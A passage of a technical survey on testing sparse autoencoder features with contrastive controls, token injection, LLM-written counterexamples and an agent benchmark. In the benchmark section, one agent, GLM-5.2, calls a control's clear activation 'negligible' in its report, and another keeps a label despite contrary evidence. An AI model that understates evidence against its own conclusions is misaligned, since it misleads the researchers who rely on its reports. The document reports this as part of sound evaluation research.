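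Results on scrambled text are hard to interpret either way. A feature for apologies might fire on the scrambled sentence in the table because the model can still work out what it means, or fail to fire because the model treats the text as gibberish. The results are clearer for labels that name a language. Verma and colleagues selected mostly the same features for languages such as Thai and Japanese after shuffling the words, so most of those features do not depend on normal word order.

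Using the same word in another sense disturbs the text least, because the sentence stays grammatical. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses this control on SAEs for GPT-2. In each layer, 18% to 32% of the active features failed to distinguish between senses of the same word, and a dictionary four times as large gave almost the same shares. By this measure, more than two thirds of the active features respond to something beyond the word.

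The paper concludes that feature 5132 encodes word form because it fires with similar strength on different senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "dance". But these words have no form in common. The feature may instead respond to something that all the test sentences share, such as their structure. Testing it on neutral sentences without any of the 232 words would help check this.

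### Emotion without emotion words

Emotion is a natural subject for tests of necessity, because people often convey an emotion without naming it. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 short stories that each evoke one of eight emotions through the situation alone. A story about rage must not contain "furious", "livid", "fury" or "lost his temper". In one rage story, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. Each story has a neutral partner with the same characters, objects and setting. In the neutral partner to this story, the fund has grown by four percent, and the man adds the figures to a spreadsheet. The two texts have 82 and 81 words.

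To test a feature labelled "anger", the collection contains 24 stories about rage, their 24 neutral partners and, as hard negatives, 168 stories about the other seven emotions (author's calculation). It also contains 48 vivid descriptions without any human drama, such as a lathe cutting brass. If the feature also fires on these descriptions, it may be responding to vivid writing rather than emotion.

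The stories do not name emotions, but they contain words that neutral texts usually lack, such as "wrong", "death" and "died". Keeman ran a simple sentiment tool that adds up scores for individual words. It rated the emotional story as more negative than the neutral text in about 69% of all possible pairs (author's calculation). None of the strongly positive or negative words it recognised names an emotion. A feature with an AUROC of 0.69 on these texts therefore separates them no better than this tool does.

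A more advanced classifier, which uses context, identified the intended emotion in only 5.2% of the stories, compared with 82.5% of texts that contain emotion words. The classifier may rely on emotion words, or the stories may not clearly evoke one emotion. Asking independent readers which emotion each story evokes could settle this.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested six models on an earlier set of 96 such stories. Classifiers trained on the models' vectors distinguished emotional from neutral stories with an AUROC of 1.000. Their AUROC for telling the eight emotions apart was 1% to 7% lower than on texts with emotion words. A model's vectors can therefore carry information about emotion even when the text contains no emotion words.

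Words that describe the situation could still explain much of the result, because the classifiers reached 1.000 in the early layers, where models mainly process individual words. The classifiers also used the model's whole vector, so their success does not mean that any single SAE feature responds to emotion. Measuring SAE feature activations on Keeman's pairs would test that directly.

### Features chosen by their words

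Vocabulary is a bigger concern for claims about reasoning features, because some researchers use vocabulary to find those features. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They noticed that such models often use words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", and assumed that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model.

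To build a vocabulary, they compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with standard written solutions to the same problems. They took the words whose frequency differed most, removed those that are common in books, and chose ten from the remainder. They then scored each of the SAE's 65,536 features by how strongly it responds near these words:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{\neg R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg R}}$$

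Here $\mu_i^{R}$ is the feature's mean activation in a window from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\neg R}$ is its mean activation everywhere else. Dividing by the sums gives the feature's share of all activity in each kind of position. $H_i$ is an entropy that ranges from 0, if the feature responds near only one of the ten words, to 1, if it responds equally near all ten. With $\alpha = 0.7$, a feature that responds equally near two of the ten words has its first term multiplied by 0.43 (author's calculation).

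The entropy term penalises a feature that fires only on "wait", but not one that fires on hesitant words in general. The score therefore cannot distinguish a feature for reasoning from one for reasoning models' writing style.

Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to follow uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with seven of these features and measured its accuracy on three benchmarks. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the best feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 correct answers to 20 (author's calculation). The best gains on the other two were 2.2 points on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, and 4 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

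These are the best results among seven features, and no single feature produced all three. The researchers had used accuracy on MATH-500 to narrow down the 46 features, so the gain on that benchmark was measured on problems already used to select features. Longer reasoning does not explain the AIME result, because the feature with the largest gain made the answers slightly shorter.

They also report that the features exist in the model trained to reason but not in the base model. This fits their interpretation, but a feature for hesitant words could also appear only after training if the training taught the model to write such words.

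### Putting the words into other text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested reasoning features by inserting words into text that contains no reasoning. By their criteria, a genuine reasoning feature fires more on reasoning than on other text, stays silent on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keeps firing when the reasoning is reworded. The second criterion rules out features that fire on those phrases alone, and the third rules out features that fire only when particular words are present.

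They selected candidates by comparing 1,000 pieces of reasoning with 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, each up to 64 tokens long. The reasoning came from one of two datasets: s1K, which contains difficult mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, which covers a wide range of questions. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection made up mostly of web pages and documents. They scored each text by the feature's maximum activation and measured the difference between the two groups with Cohen's d:

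$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{R} - \bar a_i^{N}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_R^2 + s_N^2\right)}$$

$\bar a_i^{R}$ and $\bar a_i^{N}$ are the feature's average scores on reasoning and ordinary text, and $s_R$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. This form of $s_{\text{pooled}}$ applies to groups of equal size. If a feature averages 30 on reasoning and 20 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 12.5 in both groups, $d$ is 0.8. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates.

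For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts, along with the most activating sequences of two and three tokens. They inserted these into ordinary text in eight ways:

- Four strategies use three single tokens. They put the tokens at the start, scatter them through the text, substitute them for random words, or add them as a list with commas.
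- Two strategies insert either two two-token sequences or one three-token sequence at random places.
- Two strategies insert a token together with the words that often precede it.

They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each feature by the strategy that produced the largest effect. If the difference is statistically significant, a feature is "token-driven" when $d$ is at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" when it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "weakly token-driven" when it is between 0.2 and 0.5. All other features are "context-dependent".

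The main experiments cover 14 configurations, one for each combination of seven model layers and the two datasets. The table shows some of these, along with two of the additional configurations, which use the older Gemma-2-2B. Each row except the average describes 100 candidates.

| Model and layer | Dataset | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | s1K | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
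| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | General Inquiry | 33 | 8 | 15 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | s1K | 38 | 16 | 21 | 25 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | s1K | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | s1K | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | s1K | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Average of the 14 main configurations (author's calculation) | both | 44 | 12 | 18 | 26 |
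| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | s1K | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General Inquiry | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidate features respond to inserted words across 22 configurations, but that range fits only the 14 main ones. Including the other eight, which use three more models or a different method of ranking candidates, widens the range to 43% to 96% (author's calculation).

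The results vary widely even within one model, so no single percentage describes how much SAE features depend on words. In Gemma-3-12B, 55 of the 100 candidates for s1K are context-dependent at layer 22, but only 21 are at layer 17 and 25 at layer 27. In Gemma-3-4B, the figure is 10 or 11 at each of the three layers.

### What a response to a word shows

The headline range includes small effects. If the activations are normally distributed with equal spread, a $d$ of 0.2 means that an altered text scores higher than an unaltered one in 56% of pairs, compared with 50% if the words have no effect. The figure rises to 64% at a $d$ of 0.5 and 71% at 0.8 (author's calculation). Even in a loose sense, "token-driven" is a generous description of a feature with a $d$ near 0.2.

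Counting only large effects lowers the range in the main experiments from 45–90% to 23–66%. In Gemma-2-2B, only one or two of the 100 candidates show a large effect, and most of those that respond are in the weakest class. Words strongly activate most candidates in Gemma-3-4B on s1K, but not in Gemma-2-2B.

Taking the strongest of eight effects also favours a positive result. The main problem is that a feature can count as token-driven even if it responds when its words open a text but not when they appear in the middle. Chance is a smaller problem. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so fewer than one in 100 unresponsive features should reach 0.2 by chance, even after eight attempts (author's calculation).

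The comparison texts in the injection experiment have no inserted words. Putting three neutral tokens at the start of these texts would show how much of the effect comes from the particular words and how much from the insertion. This matters because putting the injected tokens at the start was the most effective strategy for about 70% of features in Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, and some SAE features respond to the beginning of a text. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* when their results changed with the first word of a sentence.

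Longer insertions raise a different problem, because they can contain some of the property being tested. Inserting "wait, that can't be right" into a recipe arguably adds a small piece of reasoning, whereas "wait" alone adds only a word.

A response to a word also does not show that context adds nothing. The table gives activations for two invented features.

| Text | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
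| Ordinary text | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary text with "wait" inserted | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning without "wait" | 0 | 20 |
| Reasoning with "wait" | 10 | 40 |

Token injection compares only the first two rows, where the two features have identical values. Feature A detects the word "wait", so the label "reasoning" would be wrong. Feature B responds to reasoning even without the word, but it is twice as active on reasoning that contains it, so the same label would be incomplete. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not rule out features that respond to both words and reasoning.

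Their activation figures suggest that words do not always account for the full response. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the candidates' mean activation on s1K rises from 417 on ordinary text to 550 after injection, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The medians are much lower, which suggests that a few very active features dominate the mean. Median activation rises from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so injection closes only 36% of the gap (author's calculation).

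The test can also miss features that depend on words. A feature that responds to "but" already fires on any ordinary text containing "but", so adding another one hardly changes its maximum activation. The test would then wrongly class the feature as context-dependent.

This could explain an odd pattern in the results. Ma and colleagues measured how much of a feature's activation on reasoning falls on its 30 most activating tokens. In all seven model layers, more General Inquiry candidates than s1K candidates concentrate over half of their activation on these tokens. Yet in five of the layers, more of the General Inquiry candidates are context-dependent, although one would expect them to respond more to injection. The top tokens may be common in ordinary text, or the features may respond to them only in certain contexts. Removing the tokens from ordinary texts before testing the features on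 them would help to distinguish these explanations.

Finally, the candidates were weak evidence for reasoning features to begin with. In one configuration, their average AUROC was 0.667, meaning that reasoning text scored higher than ordinary text in only about two-thirds of pairs. The lists for the two datasets also overlapped little, with only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates appearing on both at each of the six Gemma 3 layers. Many candidates probably respond to the subject or style of one dataset, since solutions to mathematics problems differ from ordinary text in much more than reasoning.

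The experiment therefore shows that a large difference in activation between reasoning and ordinary text is poor evidence for a reasoning feature. It does not directly test the 46 features from the ReasonScore study, because Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but chose their candidates by Cohen's d. They tested the context-dependent features separately, with counterexamples written by a language model.

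### Why an SAE might favour words

A feature that follows a word instead of a property may be a result of how SAEs work. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, in which the vector for a piece of reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and always has the same strength $a$. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The SAE's dictionary contains exactly these $k$ directions, all at right angles to one another, so it could represent $h$ perfectly if activity were not penalized.

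But activity does have a cost. The SAE chooses the activations $z$ that minimise the squared error plus a penalty:

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions, $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the activations' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The argument has four steps.

1. Because the directions are at right angles, the SAE can choose each activation separately.
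2. The best choice is to reduce every component of $h$ by $\lambda/2$ and set it to zero if it is smaller than that.
3. The cue lies in one direction, so it keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$, provided that $a$ is large enough.
4. The varying part is divided among $k-1$ directions, each with a typical strength of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As the number of directions grows, most of these strengths fall below $\lambda/2$ and become zero.

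The theorem puts an upper limit on how much of the varying part survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $z_{2:k}$ contains all activations except the cue's, and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The next table gives an example with $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The shares are fractions of squared length, and all figures are the author's calculations.

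| Directions in the varying part | Typical strength in each | Share of the cue kept | Limit on the share of the varying part kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 56% | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 56% | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 56% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The cue and the varying part are equally strong in the original vector, but with 144 directions almost none of the varying part remains. A similar theorem covers SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of applying a penalty.

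Much of this conclusion follows from the assumptions. The model assumes that all pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If reasoning also had a stable direction of its own, the SAE would keep it just as it keeps the cue. The experiments are meant to test whether such a direction exists. The model also fixes the dictionary in advance, whereas a real SAE learns far more directions than there are dimensions, and they are not at right angles. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training.

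Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. The subject of a passage usually stays the same from one word to the next, while grammar and word choice change constantly. Standard training does not use this difference because it treats every token as a separate example. A token's vector does contain information about earlier tokens, but training does not reward a feature for staying active through a passage. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology could switch on and off without any extra penalty.

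Their solution is to train on pairs of neighbouring tokens. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and add a term to the training objective that rewards these features for being similar on the two tokens of a pair:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\right)}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs in a training batch, $z_t^{(i)}$ contains the high-level activations at the second token of pair $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ contains those at the first, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The denominator compares each second token with the first tokens of all the pairs, so features that are the same everywhere cannot satisfy the objective. A second term compares each first token with the second tokens of all the pairs.

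Bhalla and colleagues tested the result on exam questions, using the small model Pythia-160m. The high-level features grouped tokens by the question's subject and by individual question. A Matryoshka SAE also separates general from specific features but lacks the new training term, and its features grouped the tokens mainly by part of speech. Changing the training method produced different features from the same model, so local features are at least partly a product of the method.

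A feature that stays active through a passage may be responding to the topic, the language or the format of an exam question rather than to the passage's meaning. Such a feature might pass a test that inserts single words but fail one with a control that preserves the topic.

### Tasks that words alone can solve

Some studies test groups of SAE features by measuring how well a classifier performs using them. If words alone are enough for the task, good performance does not show that the features capture anything beyond vocabulary.

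Bondielli and colleagues trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from SAE activations at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. To check whether the classifiers relied only on word identity, they repeated the test with a randomly assigned label for each word, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. Accuracy fell from 0.88 with the real labels to 0.54 with the random ones. They conclude that word identity plays only a minor role.

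Another of their results casts doubt on this conclusion. They also trained a classifier on the layer 0 vectors, which depend only on the token and not its context, and its accuracy was also 0.88. Knowing the word is therefore enough to match the SAE features' accuracy. Random labels are instead harder because a classifier can work out an unfamiliar word's real part of speech from similar words, but has no way to work out its random label.

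The random labels show that the classifier does more than memorise arbitrary pairs of words and labels, but not that it uses the context. A better test would use only words that can be more than one part of speech, such as "drink". Bondielli and colleagues found that their verb features also fire on such words when they are used as nouns, which suggests that the word form matters a good deal.

A similar objection applies to an experiment with SHIFT, a method for removing bias from a classifier. A person inspects the SAE features that influence the classifier most and switches off those irrelevant to its task. Marks and colleagues, who developed the method, tried it on a classifier that distinguishes nurses from professors by their biographies. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, so the classifier was only 63% accurate on biographies in which the two were unrelated.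 Switching off 55 features raised its accuracy to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93%, matching a classifier trained on unbiased data.

Switching off features that respond to single words is enough to get most of this improvement. Ten of the 55 features come from the SAE directly after the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined any words. Switching off only these ten gives 85.6% accuracy, and switching off only the other 45 gives 84%. The difference is larger for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy, where switching off the ten gives 72.3%, the other 45 gives 58.5%, and all 55 gives 76%.

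The task does not require an SAE. A classifier trained on the model's layer-1 vectors reaches 93.7% accuracy after pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" are deleted from the biased training data. The same method reaches 86.5% at layer 4, which the original experiment used.

SHIFT may still work, but a task with such obvious cues cannot show whether it removes a concept or only the words associated with it. A harder task would involve a bias that no list of words can remove, such as a preference for answers that flatter the reader over correct ones.

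## Can language models design and read these tests?

Writing controls by hand is slow, and a dictionary may hold over 100,000 features. Language models can write controls much faster. Some researchers also let the models choose what to test next and judge the result, which makes the outcome harder to check.

If a tester fixes the controls in advance, every feature is tested on the same texts, so the scores are comparable. The share of controls on which a feature fires also estimates how often it fires wrongly on texts of that kind. But fixed controls only cover cues that someone thought of, which is why testing with the Portuguese evaluation texts missed a possible response to Brazil.

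In an adaptive search, the tester studies a feature's activations before deciding what to write, and continues or stops according to the results. This can expose a cue that nobody expected. However, each feature gets different texts, and the tester writes them to cause errors, so three errors in 50 such texts do not mean the feature errs on 6% of ordinary text.

### Searching for counterexamples

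Ma and colleagues used an adaptive search on the candidate reasoning features that token injection had left unexplained. They took up to 20 from each of their 14 main configurations, for a total of 248. Google's Gemini 3 Pro handled each feature as follows:

1. It received the feature's top tokens, a few pieces of reasoning that strongly activate it, and the activation at each token. From these it stated a hypothesis about the pattern the feature detects.
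2. It wrote five texts that follow this pattern but contain no reasoning, as possible false positives.
3. It wrote five paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning texts, as possible false negatives. These were meant to keep the reasoning but change the vocabulary, sentence structure or style.
4. The researchers' program measured the feature's maximum activation on each text.
5. The writing and measuring continued until there were three valid counterexamples of each kind, or for ten rounds at most.

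Let $M$ be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A text without reasoning is a valid false positive if its activation $A$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and a paraphrase is a valid false negative if $A$ is below a tenth of that threshold:

$$A > \tau = 0.5\,M \quad\text{(false positive)}, \qquad A < 0.1\,\tau = 0.05\,M \quad\text{(false negative)}$$

If $M$ is 600, a false positive must have an activation above 300 and a false negative must have one below 30. Activations between these values count as neither, so a weak response to a recipe is not an error.

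Gemini then wrote a final description of each feature and classified it as a genuine reasoning feature or not. It accepted none of the 248 and rejected 236 with high confidence (author's calculation). It also rejected all 117 features that Ma and colleagues tested this way from three other models.

For feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B, the search suggested a trigger that the injection experiment missed. One of the feature's top texts works out how many stamps Lily has left after losing one of six. The feature did not fire on a paraphrase with the same subtraction, but its activation was about 677 on a text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table", the same level as on real problem-solving. Gemini concluded that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to". Injection may have missed this phrase because it is longer than the sequences of two or three tokens used in that experiment.

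### What the counterexamples prove

One valid counterexample refutes the claim that a feature fires on all reasoning and on nothing else, but not the weaker claim that it usually fires on reasoning and seldom on other text. A persistent search would find exceptions to the stronger claim for most features.

A fairly good feature could easily fail under this stopping rule. Gemini can write 50 texts of each kind in ten rounds. Suppose a feature errs independently on one in ten texts of each kind. The search then has a 79% chance of finding at least three counterexamples of each kind (author's calculation).

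The number of rounds the search needed is more informative than the verdict. Ma and colleagues report it for 153 features and don't explain why the other 95 are missing. For 115 of the 153, the search needed at most two rounds, so at least three of the first ten texts of each kind succeeded. A feature that errs on one text in ten would fail this quickly only about 0.5% of the time (author's calculation), so most of these features err far more often on the texts Gemini wrote.

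This argument depends on the texts being valid counterexamples, and some of the published ones are doubtful. One supposedly non-reasoning text describes how to find which car tyre is low, starting with the recommended pressure on the door label. Many readers would call that reasoning. One supposed paraphrase only states that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries, which involves no reasoning, so a reasoning feature should not activate on it.

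Gemini wrote the hypotheses and the texts and gave the verdicts, and Ma and colleagues report no check by people or another model. In a better design, independent readers would sort the texts into reasoning and non-reasoning without seeing the activations, and only the texts they sorted as intended would count.

The paper also lacks a comparison with features known to be sound, so readers can't tell how often the search rejects a sound one. Researchers could run the same search on features whose labels a program can check, such as Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script. If Gemini rejected most of those too, its rejection of all 248 reasoning candidates would be weak evidence against them.

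The search is good evidence that many of these candidates depend on set phrases, because anyone can read the examples and repeat the measurements. The count of zero genuine features is much weaker evidence, because it relies on Gemini's judgement, which has an unknown error rate.

### Ten agents, twenty concepts

In SAEScientist-Bench, the language model also has to find the feature. Tan and colleagues ran ten agents three times on each of 20 tasks, 600 investigations in total. Each investigation averaged about eight requests to the SAE (author's calculation). The agents decided what to write, which features to compare and when to stop.

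The table gives averages over all tasks and runs. The Activation score measures how well the submitted feature separates the concept from the controls, and the Rank score measures how prominent the feature is on texts with the concept. The reference features score 98.92 on Activation and 100 on Rank.

| Agent | Activation score | Rank score | Different texts written | Features tested | Same feature in all three runs |
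|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 92.91 | 74.30 | 38.9 | 32.0 | 50% of tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.01 | 73.45 | 51.2 | 13.6 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.89 | 75.35 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.90 | 70.25 | 37.5 | 16.1 | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.11 | 67.21 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.03 | 51.65 | 115.1 | 20.2 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.78 | 69.49 | 83.4 | 67.3 | 55% |
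| GLM-5.2 | 84.85 | 47.66 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.19 | 55.63 | 51.4 | 22.8 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.36 | 46.92 | 87.9 | 21.9 | 30% |

An Activation score of 92.91 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965, and 98.92 to about 0.995, if no task's score was cut off at zero (author's calculation). The best agents therefore come close to the reference features on this measure. The order of the top agents is uncertain. For example, Sonnet 5's score is less than one point behind Kimi K3's, but it has a standard deviation of 3.47 points between runs.

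The agents worked in very different ways. Sol wrote the most texts, varying their topic, length and language, but compared few features. Opus 5 compared four times as many features on fewer texts. Kimi K3 made few requests for candidate features and seldom requested more once it had started comparing them.

Agents that wrote more texts or tested more features did not tend to get higher Activation scores. Across the ten agents, the rank correlation with the Activation score is −0.32 for the number of texts written and −0.07 for the number of features tested (author's calculation). With so few agents, neither differs clearly from zero. Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends on writing informative counterexamples and reading the results correctly. Their case studies support this, although the team did not score the quality of the texts separately.

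Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 submitted the reference feature about equally often, in 25 and 24 of 60 investigations each, but they missed it in different ways. Opus 5 tested the reference feature directly in another 27 investigations and chose a different one. Sonnet 5 did this only nine times, but in 21 investigations the reference feature appeared among its candidates and it never tested it.

A model can have good reason to reject the reference feature. On the Portuguese task, Opus 4.8 preferred feature 27283, which did not activate on the French text about Brazil that had activated the reference feature. Opus 4.8 still got a low Rank score on that task because the benchmark measures prominence against the reference feature.

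Even the most consistent agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, submitted the same feature in all three runs on only 55% of the tasks (last column of the table). Several features may fit one concept about equally well, so a different answer isn't necessarily wrong. But anyone using an agent's answer can't conclude from a single run that the submitted feature is the best one in the dictionary.

### Good tests, wrong conclusions

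Some agents designed a suitable test and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. For the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 made a sound language swap by writing a passage about buying bread at a bakery and translating it into Spanish and English. Feature 114418 scored 3.81 on the Portuguese passage, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English.

Opus 5 submitted the feature as a Portuguese feature even though it responded more to the English translation than to the original, and it then did badly on the evaluation texts. Tan and colleagues print only these three texts from the investigation. Other texts may have favoured the feature, which does respond strongly to some Portuguese sentences, but the English result was still a clear warning.

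GLM-5.2, an agent from the company Z.ai, made a similar mistake when looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. It began well, with two texts about patients, one with headaches and one with a sore throat, and a series of controls:

- Texts about scheduling operating rooms and about how the drug metformin works keep the medical topic without a patient's symptoms. They ruled out a candidate that fired on medical text of all kinds.
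- A customer's complaint about a damaged product copies the form of a symptom report. It says when the problem began, rates dissatisfaction at 9 out of 10 and mentions earlier complaints. It ruled out a candidate that responded more to this text than to real symptoms.
- The history of a 55-year-old accountant covers his family, work, drinking and allergies, and his father's fatal heart attack. It keeps the format of a clinical note but gives him no symptoms.

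GLM-5.2 also rejected a candidate that fired on the headache but not on the sore throat. The feature it chose passed all these tests except the last, the accountant's history, on which it scored 70.25. GLM-5.2 dismissed this response as negligible in its report.

The label "patient histories" would fit these results better than "symptoms". Tan and colleagues do not give the feature's activations on the two symptom texts, so it may still respond more strongly when symptoms are present. Even then, it would be a feature for clinical notes rather than one specific to symptoms.

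Agents can also disagree about how much leakage to accept. In the real estate task, Sol and Grok 4.6 both rejected feature 84434 because it responded to other advertisements. Kimi K3 also noticed some leakage, but submitted the feature because it covered a wide range of listings. The task did not specify how to weigh missed listings against false alarms, so neither choice is simply wrong.

A rule written before the measurements would prevent some of these errors. For example, the agent could commit to rejecting any feature that scores higher on a translation than on the Portuguese original, or whose score on a control is more than half its average score on the positives. A program could then apply the rule, so the agent could not explain away a failing score. The agent would still design the texts, which these agents often did well.

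### Texts that resemble a feature's own examples

In the sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, only writes texts and does not choose the next test or judge the result. The 15 example passages are the ten most activating passages and five from a sample that favours strong activations. Each consists of an activating token with ten tokens on either side. The model writes all ten new texts in a single request because separate requests produced less varied texts.

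If $x_{j,t}$ is the model's vector at token $t$ of generated text $j$, the sensitivity of feature $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \max_t f_i(x_{j,t}) > 0 \,\right]$$

Any activation above zero counts, however weak. A low score therefore means that the feature was completely inactive on many of the texts.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features at random and kept 2,061. They excluded features that activated too rarely to provide 15 passages, and those that activated on fewer than 90% of their own passages once the passages were shortened. The second rule ensures that a low score does not simply reflect the loss of earlier context, but it may favour simple features.

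Most of the features scored well. The exceptions include the 82 features mentioned earlier, which had high-scoring labels but fired on half of the new texts or fewer. Ten texts per feature give only a rough estimate, so chance could explain some of these low scores. If all 1,347 features with high-scoring labels had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or lower, but fewer than one would score 0.2 or lower (author's calculation). Tian and colleagues found 23 features that scored 0.2 or lower.

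They also checked the texts, which makes their result easier to trust than Gemini's verdicts. Human judges reviewed 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature and rated only one as unrelated to that feature's examples. GPT-4.1-mini also did not simply copy the examples. A new text and a real example shared a sequence of five or more tokens in 3.1% of comparisons, while two real examples did so in 3.7%.

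Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE. One possible cause is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for mathematics might not fire on algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature. The comparison between sizes is somewhat uneven, though, because the selection rules excluded 51% of features in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million.

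This test and the paraphrases in the counterexample search can give opposite results for the same feature. GPT-4.1-mini stays close to the examples, so many of its texts for feature 4010 would probably contain "First, I need to", and the feature would fire on them. Gemini wrote its paraphrases to avoid such phrases. A feature that passes this test but fails on the paraphrases fires reliably on its usual kind of text but depends on the wording.

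### Testing the label or the feature

In standard scoring, a language model predicts a feature's activations from its label. The test can also be reversed, so that a language model writes texts that fit the label and the researcher checks whether the feature fires on them. Tian and colleagues point out that when this reversed test fails, either the label or the feature may be at fault. They avoid this ambiguity by not using labels.

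Tian and colleagues' method, which generates texts from a feature's own examples, cannot test a label by itself. Comparing those texts with texts written from the label can show whether the label or the feature is at fault. Suppose a feature labelled "fruit" fires only on watermelons. It will fire on most texts written from its examples but miss most texts written from the label, so the label is too broad. If a feature misses many texts of both kinds, the feature itself is unreliable. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the prompt in early experiments, the new texts activated the features less often. They believe some of the labels were too general.

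The table compares these methods with the two discussed earlier in this section.

| Method | Tests specificity | Tests sensitivity | Hard negatives | Adapts to the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from the label | Yes | Weakly, because few random texts have the property | Only if the tester adds them | No |
| Writing texts from the label | No | Yes | None | No |
| Writing texts from the feature's examples | No | Yes | None | No |
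| Counterexample search | Yes | Yes | Written for each feature | Yes |
| Evaluation texts in SAEScientist-Bench | Yes | Yes | Eight per concept | No |

How well a label's score measures specificity therefore depends on whether the tester adds hard negatives, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does to some extent. With random texts alone, the label "reasoning" could score well for feature 4010, because few random texts use "First, I need to" to describe housework.

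A tester can also turn a counterexample from an adaptive search into a fixed control. For feature 4010, the tester could write 50 descriptions of household chores that begin with "First, I need to", and 50 of the same chores without the phrase. Independent readers would confirm that none of the texts contains reasoning. Running every candidate feature on all 100 texts would show how often each feature responds to the phrase, and whether feature 4010 is unusual.

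## What follows about the model when a feature passes or fails?

Contrastive probes test what makes a feature fire, not whether the language model uses it. The encoder vector $w_i$ determines when feature $i$ fires, while the decoder direction $d_i$ determines what it adds to the SAE's reconstruction. The model's later layers receive the vector $x$, not the activation $f_i$, so the feature matters to them only if they respond to differences along $d_i$. A feature could fire on every apology and nothing else even if the later layers ignore its direction or get the same information from another direction.

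### Activation and steering in the benchmark

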